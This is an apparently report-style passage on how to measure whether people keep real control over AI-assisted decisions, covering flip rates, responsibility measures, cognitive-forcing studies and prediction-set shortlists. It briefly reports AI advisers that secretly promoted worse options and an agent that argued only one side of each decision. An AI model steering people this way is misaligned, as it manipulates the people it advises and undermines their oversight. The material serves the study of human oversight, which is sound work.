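In principle, we can divide the remainder in two:

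H(Z | Y) = I(Z; J | Y) + H(Z | Y, J)

J is the person's own judgement, such as the priorities she wrote down beforehand. The first term on the right is the information her judgement adds once we know what the system did. The second is what remains unexplained once we know both.

Two different groups could produce the same 0.58 bits of entropy, along with the same agreement rate and flip rate. In one, 72 people in 100 follow any lean, and the other 28 hold firm views, split evenly between the options. If we knew everyone's views, we could predict every choice, so all 0.58 bits reflect judgement. In the other group, nobody has a view, and each person follows the lean except for random slips 14% of the time, so all 0.58 bits are noise.

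Asking people to make the same decision again, without reminding them of their first answer, would help to separate these groups. People with firm views would usually choose the same option, while slips would vary. But consistency doesn't prove judgement, because a shopper who always takes the can on the left is also consistent.

The measure can also give a person too little credit. If the official wrote the criteria and the system applies them perfectly, she may approve every plan. Her unique share at the approval stage will then be zero, because her influence is already in Y. An attentive reviewer will also have a unique share of zero if the system happened to make no mistakes during the period studied.

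### Red and green lights in a factory

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on 60 students who played quality controllers. The length of a rectangle on the screen gave an uncertain clue to whether an item was defective. An automated system also judged the item, and a small square turned red for defective or green for intact. The students accepted or rejected the item and immediately learned whether they had been right.

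Every student worked with two systems, one that was right 87% of the time and one that was right 69% of the time. For half the students, the rectangles were about as informative as the better system, and for the rest, about as informative as the worse one. Douer and Meyer calculated the share a perfectly rational person would contribute in each case, then measured what students actually contributed.

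| Student's own information | System | Human share predicted | Human share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when students with weak information used the strong system. These students contributed nearly four times as much as they should have, which made their decisions worse. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square. Douer and Meyer attribute the excess contribution to overconfidence.

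A second experiment, with 30 students who all had weak information, compared two versions of the system with different priorities. Both were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones, but one put so much weight on catching defects that it flagged 65% of intact items. The model predicts that a rational person will rely much less on a system whose priorities differ from her own, even if it has better information. The predicted human share was 73% with the overcautious system and 12% with the other, while the measured shares were 85% and 43%. So the transport official has a reason to take more of the decision herself if the system gives the most weight to cost and she cares most about hospital patients.

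Students also rated how much they had contributed compared with the system. Across the six combinations of person and system in the two experiments, average ratings closely tracked measured shares (correlation 0.94). This result is more encouraging than that of the shared-mouse experiment, where people could barely tell forced stops from free ones. But the students had the advantages of seeing the system's recommendation separately from their own evidence, making the same decision many times and getting immediate feedback.

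A correlation among six averages also can't show whether the students claimed too much credit overall. Douer and Meyer rescaled the ratings before comparing them with the measured shares, so the comparison shows only that the students felt more responsible in the conditions where they contributed more. The ratings depended mainly on how good the students thought the system was, and less on what they had contributed. Someone who wrongly thinks a system is poor may therefore feel more responsible than she is.

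### How much choice a menu offers

The measures of influence so far mostly start from the options people see. A separate literature in economics tries to measure the menu itself. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three plausible principles:

- All menus with only one option offer the same freedom, namely none.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
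- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Together these principles allow menus to be ranked only by their number of options. If plan A alone and plan B alone offer equal freedom, then adding plan C to each must preserve the tie, so {A, C} and {B, C} also offer equal freedom. By repeating this step, we can show that all menus of the same size offer equal freedom and that larger menus always offer more. Pattanaik and Xu call this rule the "naive principle."

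Counting options gives the wrong answer for the official. The menu of 7, 7.5 and 8 buses an hour has more options than a menu of 4 and 8, but the shorter menu offers her a much more meaningful choice. The third principle causes this error, because how much freedom an option adds depends on what is already on the menu. Eight buses alone and a ferry alone offer equal freedom, but adding 7.5 buses to the first menu gives her almost the same plan twice, while adding it to the second gives her a real alternative.

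Diversity-based measures account for how different the options are. The simplest is the range, the distance between the two most different options. It is one bus for the menu of 7, 7.5 and 8 and four buses for the menu of 4 and 8. But the range ignores everything in between, so a menu of 0 and 8 buses scores the same as one that also includes 4. Another measure groups near-duplicates and counts the groups. If plans that differ by no more than one bus belong together, 7, 7.5 and 8 count as one option. Someone still has to decide which differences matter. Two shuttle plans with the same number of buses may look like duplicates to an engineer but not to a resident whose stop is on only one of the routes.

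Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing* also surveys measures that use people's preferences. One judges a menu by its best option for the chooser. By that standard, the menu of 7, 7.5 and 8 buses scores only 25% for the official, which reflects what she lost through the filtering. But a menu containing only her ideal plan would score 100%, even though it would leave her nothing to decide. Foster discusses ways to combine the value of the best option with the number of options, which seems sensible because each corrects a fault in the other.

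*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system in which an AI agent narrows the available actions to a subset and a human picks one. Designers can adjust the size of the subset. In a test with 1,600 people playing a game about fighting wildfires, an algorithm searched for the level of human agency that led to the best performance in the game. That level needn't be the one that leaves the person the most control.

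### Responsibility for one decision

Averages are less useful for judging a single event. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals, and its chief executive resigned after an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, use this case to ask how to assess a person who acted on or ignored a system's output on one occasion. Their entropy measure can't be used here because one event doesn't show how often other outcomes would have occurred.

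They propose two other measures. One compares what a person should rationally have believed, given all the evidence, with what she would have believed from the system's evidence alone and from her own alone:

human share of the information = distance from the system's view / (distance from the system's view + distance from her own view)

Suppose the system's data suggest a 90% chance that the footbridge can carry the crowds, and the official's visit to the site suggests 30%. If the two sources are independent and she had no view to begin with, she should conclude that the chance is about 80%. This is much closer to the system's 90% than to her 30%, and by Douer and Meyer's measure of distance, her share is a little over a fifth.

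The other measure is of how reasonable her action was, given that conclusion. It equals 1 if she took the best available action and falls towards 0 the worse her action is than the best one. The exact score depends on the scale for costs and benefits. An action one unit worse than the best scores 0.37, but if we double the scale, so that the same gap counts as two units, it scores 0.14. A court could use the measure to compare two actions but should be wary of the number itself.

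In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure a person's responsibility by how close she came to deciding the outcome. Her degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for her action to be decisive. In an election won 6–5, each of the six winning voters was already decisive, so each one's degree of responsibility is 1. In an election won 11–0, five other people would have had to switch before any one voter was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

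Suppose the official's signature and the finance office's payment would each have been enough to make the shuttles run. One thing, the payment, would have to change before her signature made a difference, so her degree of responsibility is 1/2. The finance office's is also 1/2, but the degrees needn't add up to 1. If the plan had needed both the signature and the payment, the official and the finance office would each have a degree of 1. This fits the point in *From Formulation to Articulation* that interdependent contributions can't always be divided into shares.

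Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could have expected given what she knew. If the official thought the footbridge had a 20% chance of failing and that her signature would be decisive if it did, her degree of blame for the failure is 0.2. If she had no reason to suspect it would fail, her degree of blame is 0, even if her signature turned out to be decisive.

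*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which a version of this model outperformed simpler models at predicting how people divide responsibility within groups. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to how others may judge the official. Douer and Meyer object that it is deterministic and describes only known past events, so it doesn't help designers predict how much a person will contribute over thousands of uncertain decisions.

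### A good adviser also has influence

A critic could object that all this measures influence rather than authority. A minister may follow an excellent adviser 95% of the time and still have authority over the decisions, because the minister can ask for other advice or dismiss the adviser.

This is correct about formal authority, which doesn't depend on the flip rate. But the adviser has a good deal of real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and that is neither odd nor necessarily wrong. The Greenfields agent probably saved several analysts from serious errors, so a high score shouldn't count as a finding of misconduct. Nor should a low score count as a finding of independence, since the students with weak information had more influence than was good for their results.

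As with any persuasion, it matters whether the influence depends on the merits of the advice. Researchers can test this by varying the quality of the advice as well as its direction. Suppose one official follows 95% of good recommendations and 15% of bad ones, while another follows 95% of both. If bad recommendations are rare, the two officials will agree with the system at almost the same rate, even though the second defers to it just as often when its advice is bad.

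The experiment by Sabour and colleagues comes close to this test, because some of its advisers secretly promoted worse options. Nonalgorithmic reports that these advisers raised the odds of people preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight times. Their influence can't be defended on the grounds that the advice was good. That defence doesn't fully apply to the Greenfields trial either, because a coin flip decided between two defensible options.

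### Which figures could support a claim of human control

A company or public body that claims human control could mean several things by it, and each requires different evidence.

| Measure | Data needed | What a good result could support |
|---|---|---|
| Who selected | Ordinary records | A person took the last step |
| Agreement or override rate | Ordinary records | Very little on its own |
| Weight of advice | Estimates before and after the advice | Reviewers form a view of their own and partly keep it |
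| Flip rate | Recommendations varied at random | The system's preference doesn't settle choices among the options shown |
| Catch rate, with false alarms | Planted mistakes and correct items | Reviewers can stop that kind of mistake |
| Human share in bits | A long record from a stable process | The system doesn't determine the outcome, though noise may |
| Diversity and value of the menu | The options the system discarded | The filter left a real choice |
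| Degree of responsibility | A causal account of one event | A person's action made a difference on that occasion |

The first two measures take the least effort and are the easiest to quote, but they give the least support to a claim of human control. The strongest evidence would combine a low flip rate, a high catch rate with few false alarms, and an inspection of what the filter removed. Without the inspection, an organisation could pass the other tests by offering three nearly identical plans.

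Randomising recommendations about real applicants would be unfair, since some might lose a travel pass because of the experiment. The city could instead mix invented applications into its officials' work, showing each one with a high score to some officials and a low score to others. If officials approved an application 80% of the time with the high score and 30% with the low one, the flip rate would be 50 percentage points. That would be useful evidence on whether officials "draw strongly" on a score, the test in the SCHUFA ruling.

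An average can still provide some evidence in a dispute about one decision. If people choose an option 86% of the time when the system favours it and 14% of the time when it doesn't, then at least 72 of every 86 people who followed the recommendation, or about 84%, would have chosen differently if the system hadn't favoured that option. Douer and Meyer note that civil courts generally require only that a cause be more probable than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A figure of 84% would meet the first standard but not the second. But it describes a group, and an official could rebut it with a note, written before she saw the recommendation, in which she favoured the shuttles.

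## Arrangements meant to leave more of the decision with the person

If the official writes down which plan she favours before she sees the recommendation, she has evidence for a later dispute. Many researchers hope the note would also affect her decision, because she could compare her own view with the system's. Others want the system to present a case for every plan, or want her to set the criteria before it drafts anything. One group has even found reasons to forbid people from choosing anything outside a machine-made shortlist. Any of these arrangements could increase her effective control, make her decisions more accurate or only make her feel more in charge, and most studies measure just one of the three.

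### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

"Cognitive forcing" is a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested a common version on 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students.

Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, watched a visual display of each one, and classified it as normal or abnormal. The researchers had told them that an AI system was 96% accurate at this task. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer first, rated their confidence in it, and could change it after seeing the AI's.

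The researchers had set the AI's answers so that the system would seem to break down. The AI was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the display also came from different recordings, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. The people who judged first did no better overall, and in the last ten cases they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each recording had only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last ten cases, so a correct answer meant going against its advice, and judging first did not make people more likely to do that.

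It may not have made them less independent either. The gap between the groups changed by a statistically significant amount over the session (p = 0.037), but the 13-point gap in the last ten cases is about 1.7 times its standard error, so by itself it could be due to chance.

The first answers of the people who judged first did not become significantly less accurate during the session, but these people gave up some first answers that were better than their final ones. Their confidence in their first answers still fell, and it did so sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the system. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes.

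It was reasonable for them to defer to the AI, given what they had been told. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and has no reason to think their errors are related. When she and the AI disagree, she should conclude that the AI is right about 86% of the time. Writing down her own answer first doesn't change that calculation.

But her first answers contain a clue that she could easily miss. If both accuracy figures were correct, she and the AI would disagree in about two cases out of ten, but once the AI is always wrong, they disagree in about eight. She might have detected the fault by counting the disagreements, even though no single case revealed it. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to spot malfunctions because they can monitor many cases at once.

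The trial was limited because the system deteriorated quickly and always in the same order, and because participants had no patient in front of them and very little clinical information. A fault in a hospital might be subtler, and a tired doctor might find it even harder to notice.

### Where judging first helped

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to choose ingredient swaps that would make meals lower in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs led people to accept wrong suggestions less often than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful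 thinking.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The researchers had expected this of laypeople but were surprised to see it so clearly in experienced clinicians.

People who record their own answer before seeing an AI's may defer to it less without being right more often. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was correct, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first seems to have given them more control over the reading without helping them judge when to overrule the AI.

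The official may therefore gain more from judging first when she and the system are about equally good, or when the question has no right answer. If she is much worse than a system that works properly, judging first will make her more attached to her own view, and some applicants will get wrong decisions as a result.

### Making a case for every option

In the Greenfields trial, the agent argued for only one side of each decision. KIberblick reports that Herdagdelen and colleagues want agents to give the best argument for every option, or to ask for the person's view before offering their own. They also want decision points to be visible during the work. The trial shows why someone might want these remedies, but it didn't test any of them.

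Turner thinks users can get much of this now by giving the agent standing instructions to state each choice it makes and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. He also wants to be able to explain how the conclusions would change under the alternatives. That last step could have been the most useful for the Greenfields analysts, who would have learned more from two estimates on opposite sides of the board's threshold than from two good arguments about how to measure productivity.

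The computer scientist Tim Miller made a more general proposal in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most decision aids recommend something and then justify it, so the user can only accept or reject the recommendation. In what Miller calls evaluative AI, the user puts forward hypotheses and the system supplies evidence for and against each one. The system may also help the user find hypotheses worth considering, but it doesn't have to recommend one.

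If the official worked this way, she might ask about the ferry and learn that it spares the side streets but stops in high winds. She would then ask about the shuttles, and could also ask about closing the bridge in summer if she thought of it.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a similar arrangement with house prices in *Towards the New XAI*. People who saw the evidence for and against each possible price band made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people who got a recommendation, but they were also slightly more likely to reject the AI's view when it was right. This is one of the few results in which independence and accuracy rose together, though house prices have a correct answer, unlike a bus plan.

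When the system makes no recommendation, people have none to follow, so the flip rate doesn't apply. They can still be influenced in other ways. Somebody decides which options to present arguments for, and the system can write a better argument for one option than for another even if nobody intends it. A strong argument may also make a poor option seem worth serious consideration. And if the official reads three equally good arguments, she may end up picking an option without a reason to prefer it.

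An agent can also show people which decisions it made without asking them. According to Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-generated article, two recent studies found that this reduced deference and led people to consider more alternatives, but also took them more time or mental effort. Neither study involved programming agents or real stakes, and neither compared the method with asking people questions at the start. The article also describes interviews with 12 agent users. Ten said they watched the agent to catch errors, but 11 drifted to other work, so showing them more decisions will help only if they are still looking.

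### A chatbot that asks instead of answering

An adviser could avoid steering people by refusing to give answers. In its 2025 trial, BIT used the reflective chatbot to test whether this approach could address the concern that relying on chatbots weakens people's thinking.

Where one option was clearly better, the reflective chatbot was less useful than the ordinary one. It did not significantly reduce the influence of money already spent on the meeting room, and it did less to keep people on the more reliable route to the airport. The ordinary chatbot could point out the better option, while people using the reflective one had to work it out for themselves and often didn't.

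The reflective version did affect people's answers to two moral questions. People considered whether it was acceptable to switch a train to a side track, killing one person to save five, and whether it was acceptable to push a man off a bridge to save five. Most people find the push much harder to accept. Among those who considered the switch first, the gap between the two answers was significantly smaller with the reflective chatbot. BIT thinks the chatbot led people to notice how similar the cases are.

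It is hard to say whether this gave people more control. Consistency can be a sign of careful thought, but BIT mentions a reason to treat the cases differently, since pushing the man uses him as a means. A chatbot that asks only about the similarities between the cases also steers people. Researchers could separate the effect of steering from that of careful thought by randomising which questions the chatbot asks and checking whether people's answers change with them.

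People took about as long with the reflective chatbot, which asked questions, as with the ordinary one, which gave answers. The median times were 9 minutes 48 seconds and 9 minutes 49 seconds, compared with about six minutes for people without a chatbot. But an even smaller share of people finished the survey with the reflective chatbot (65%) than with the ordinary one.

### Setting the terms before the system starts

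All these arrangements come into use once there are options, or at least a question, to discuss. An official who wants the summer closure included among the options needs to influence the system earlier. If it had asked her whether the closure dates were fixed, a one-word answer could have restored a plan that she would not have recovered by reviewing the options, however carefully.

*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* describes a Google DeepMind system that asks this kind of question about pictures, stories and videos. When someone requests a picture of a cat's party, the system draws a diagram of its interpretation of the request. Solid borders mark things the person mentioned, and dashed borders things the system has assumed, such as a patio. Before the system makes the picture, the person can correct the diagram, answer questions with three to five suggested answers, or press "You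 Decide" to leave a detail to the system.

Eight Google employees tried it for half an hour, and all said the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual tools did. One said the questions revealed "the things I didn't think through". But the researchers deliberately measured only how people felt, reasoning that felt agency doesn't reliably track who contributed what, and they had no comparison group. We don't know whether the pictures matched people's intentions better, or whether some of those intentions came from the suggested answers.

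Researchers could test effective control at this stage fairly easily by giving the same system two opposite sets of criteria and checking whether the shortlists differ. If the official puts hospital patients first and gets the same three plans as a colleague who puts commuters first, the criteria they enter have no effect on the shortlist.

### Longer prompts and stronger ownership

People also tend to feel more ownership of AI-generated work when they write longer prompts. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, looked for ways to encourage longer prompts without setting a minimum length. They asked 29 people to write prompts for short stories and made short prompts tiresome to submit. In one design, people had to hold the submit button down for up to a minute, and in the other, they had to move a slider up and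 down. A 150-word prompt took no extra effort, but a 15-word prompt required moving the slider 203 times.

With both designs, people wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership than with an ordinary button. They also reported more mental demand, effort and frustration. A second experiment, with 30 people, added AI-generated ideas for expanding the prompt. Prompts became even longer, but the feeling of ownership did not increase, perhaps because the added ideas weren't the writers' own.

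The feeling may have had some basis, since a longer prompt usually rules out more of the stories the system could have written. Joshi and Vogel came close to measuring this by scoring how similar each story was to its prompt, but that score doesn't show whether a different prompt would have changed the story in ways the writer cared about. Moving a slider 203 times has no effect on the story, but people may value what they have laboured over. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice could explain part of the difference.

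Imitating a writer's style can raise their sense of ownership without any sign that they have more control. In *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 people wrote an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions, in varying order. They felt less ownership of the assisted texts, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Presenting the AI as a writing coach called Emma didn't prevent the loss. When the suggestions imitated a sample of their own writing, people felt 0.43 points more ownership, but they also took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI.

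They felt a stronger sense of authorship even though they wrote a smaller share of the words. But someone who accepts a sentence because it expresses exactly what she meant may still be directing the text.

### Choosing only from the shortlist

Some researchers propose giving people less freedom because this may improve their decisions. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI system that gives an expert a shortlist of possible answers, called a prediction set, and requires her to choose from it. The list is longer when the case is less clear.

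The method for building the list, conformal prediction, starts with past cases whose right answers are known. For each one, the researchers take the probability that the AI gave to the right answer and subtract it from 1, so a high score means that the AI was badly surprised. They then sort the scores from lowest to highest. For the list to contain the right answer at least 95% of the time, they use as a cut-off the score in this position, rounded up:

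position = 0.95 × (number of past cases + 1)

With 99 past cases, the cutoff is the 95th-lowest score. If that score is 0.92, the list for a new case includes every answer the AI gives a probability of at least 8%. The 95% is an average over many cases, and it holds only if new cases resemble the old ones.

Suppose an expert working alone is right 70% of the time. When the list includes the right answer, she picks it 86% of the time, because the list leaves out some tempting wrong answers. In 1,000 cases, the results would be as follows.

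| | Right answer on the list | Right answer missing | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Right when working alone | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Right when she must use the list | 817 | 0 | 817 |

She gets 117 more cases right, although she can no longer be right in the 50 cases where the list omits the right answer. Letting her leave the list when she disagrees with it could help only in those 50 cases, and leaving it in any of the other 950 would guarantee a mistake. Even if she recovered all 35 of the 50 cases that she would have got right alone, she would lose that gain by wrongly leaving the list in about 41 of the other 950, assuming those 41 were no harder than average.

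In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2024), 2,751 people identified objects in blurred or distorted pictures. People who had to choose from the system's list were more accurate than people who could also choose something else. Another paper tested narrowed menus in a wildfire game. Players who chose from the AI's subset of actions scored about 30% higher than people who played alone, and slightly higher than the AI agent did by itself.

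Accuracy and control can therefore conflict. A patient with a heart murmur wants the right diagnosis and may not care whose judgement produced it. If a strict list makes the right diagnosis more likely, a doctor who insists on the freedom to ignore it is protecting his own authority at her expense.

The physicians' results support both sides. In the first ten cases, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians who used it were right 81% of the time, so requiring them to accept its answer would have prevented nearly half their mistakes. In the last ten, the same rule would have reduced their accuracy from 58% to zero. Letting people overrule a system therefore lowers accuracy a little while the system works and raises it a great deal when the system fails. The 95% guarantee also depends on new cases resembling old ones, so a strict list is least reliable when new cases differ, which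 is also when people most need to choose an option outside it.

Another objection is that the list makes patients better off as a group but leaves some worse off, namely the 35 people in the table whom the expert would have diagnosed correctly without it. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez later worked with a colleague on ways to limit this kind of harm and found that doing so can lower accuracy.

The argument for a strict list hardly applies to the bus plan, because the method needs past cases with right answers, and nobody can look up how many minutes of commuters' time a patient's shorter journey is worth. The city could make a different kind of list by recording which plans officials choose when they see all 20, then setting the cut-off so that the list nearly always includes their choice. That would protect officials' preferences from the filter, but only if officials had time to read 20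 plans often enough to supply the data.

### Reserving judgement for a few decisions

All these arrangements take time, which limits their use. KIberblick reports that Herdagdelen and colleagues think a signature is becoming weaker evidence of independent judgement, and that teams should settle which decisions need such judgement and set aside time for it. Someone who has to form her own view of everything will probably start to do it carelessly, and will lose most of the time the AI saved.

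The decisions most worth reserving for the person are those where competent people could disagree and where the answer affects much of what follows. At Greenfields, this would have meant agreeing with the board on a definition of productivity before the agent wrote any code. Reviewing the final recommendation for an hour would have achieved less, because earlier choices had largely determined it. Users of Claude Code seem to work somewhat like this, since they reject far more of its plans than of its individual commands.

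However, somebody has to draw up the list of reserved decisions. If the agent chooses which questions to raise, it may treat the dates of the bridge closure as a detail and never mention them. A department could instead keep its own list, based on what mattered in earlier projects, such as dates, budgets and whose journeys count most. The official would answer those questions before opening the software.

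Routine work needs a different approach, because no single travel pass application stands out as needing careful thought. Suppose the official handles 200 a week and takes one minute to approve the system's letter, or ten minutes to judge an application without seeing the score. Judging all of them herself would take more than 33 hours, but judging ten at random would add only an hour and a half to her week. If she and the system normally disagreed about two of the ten and one week disagreed about eight, she would have good reason to stop and find out why. A fault affecting only one clinic's letters could still go unnoticed for months, unless she also chose some of her ten from cases where she knows something the system doesn't.
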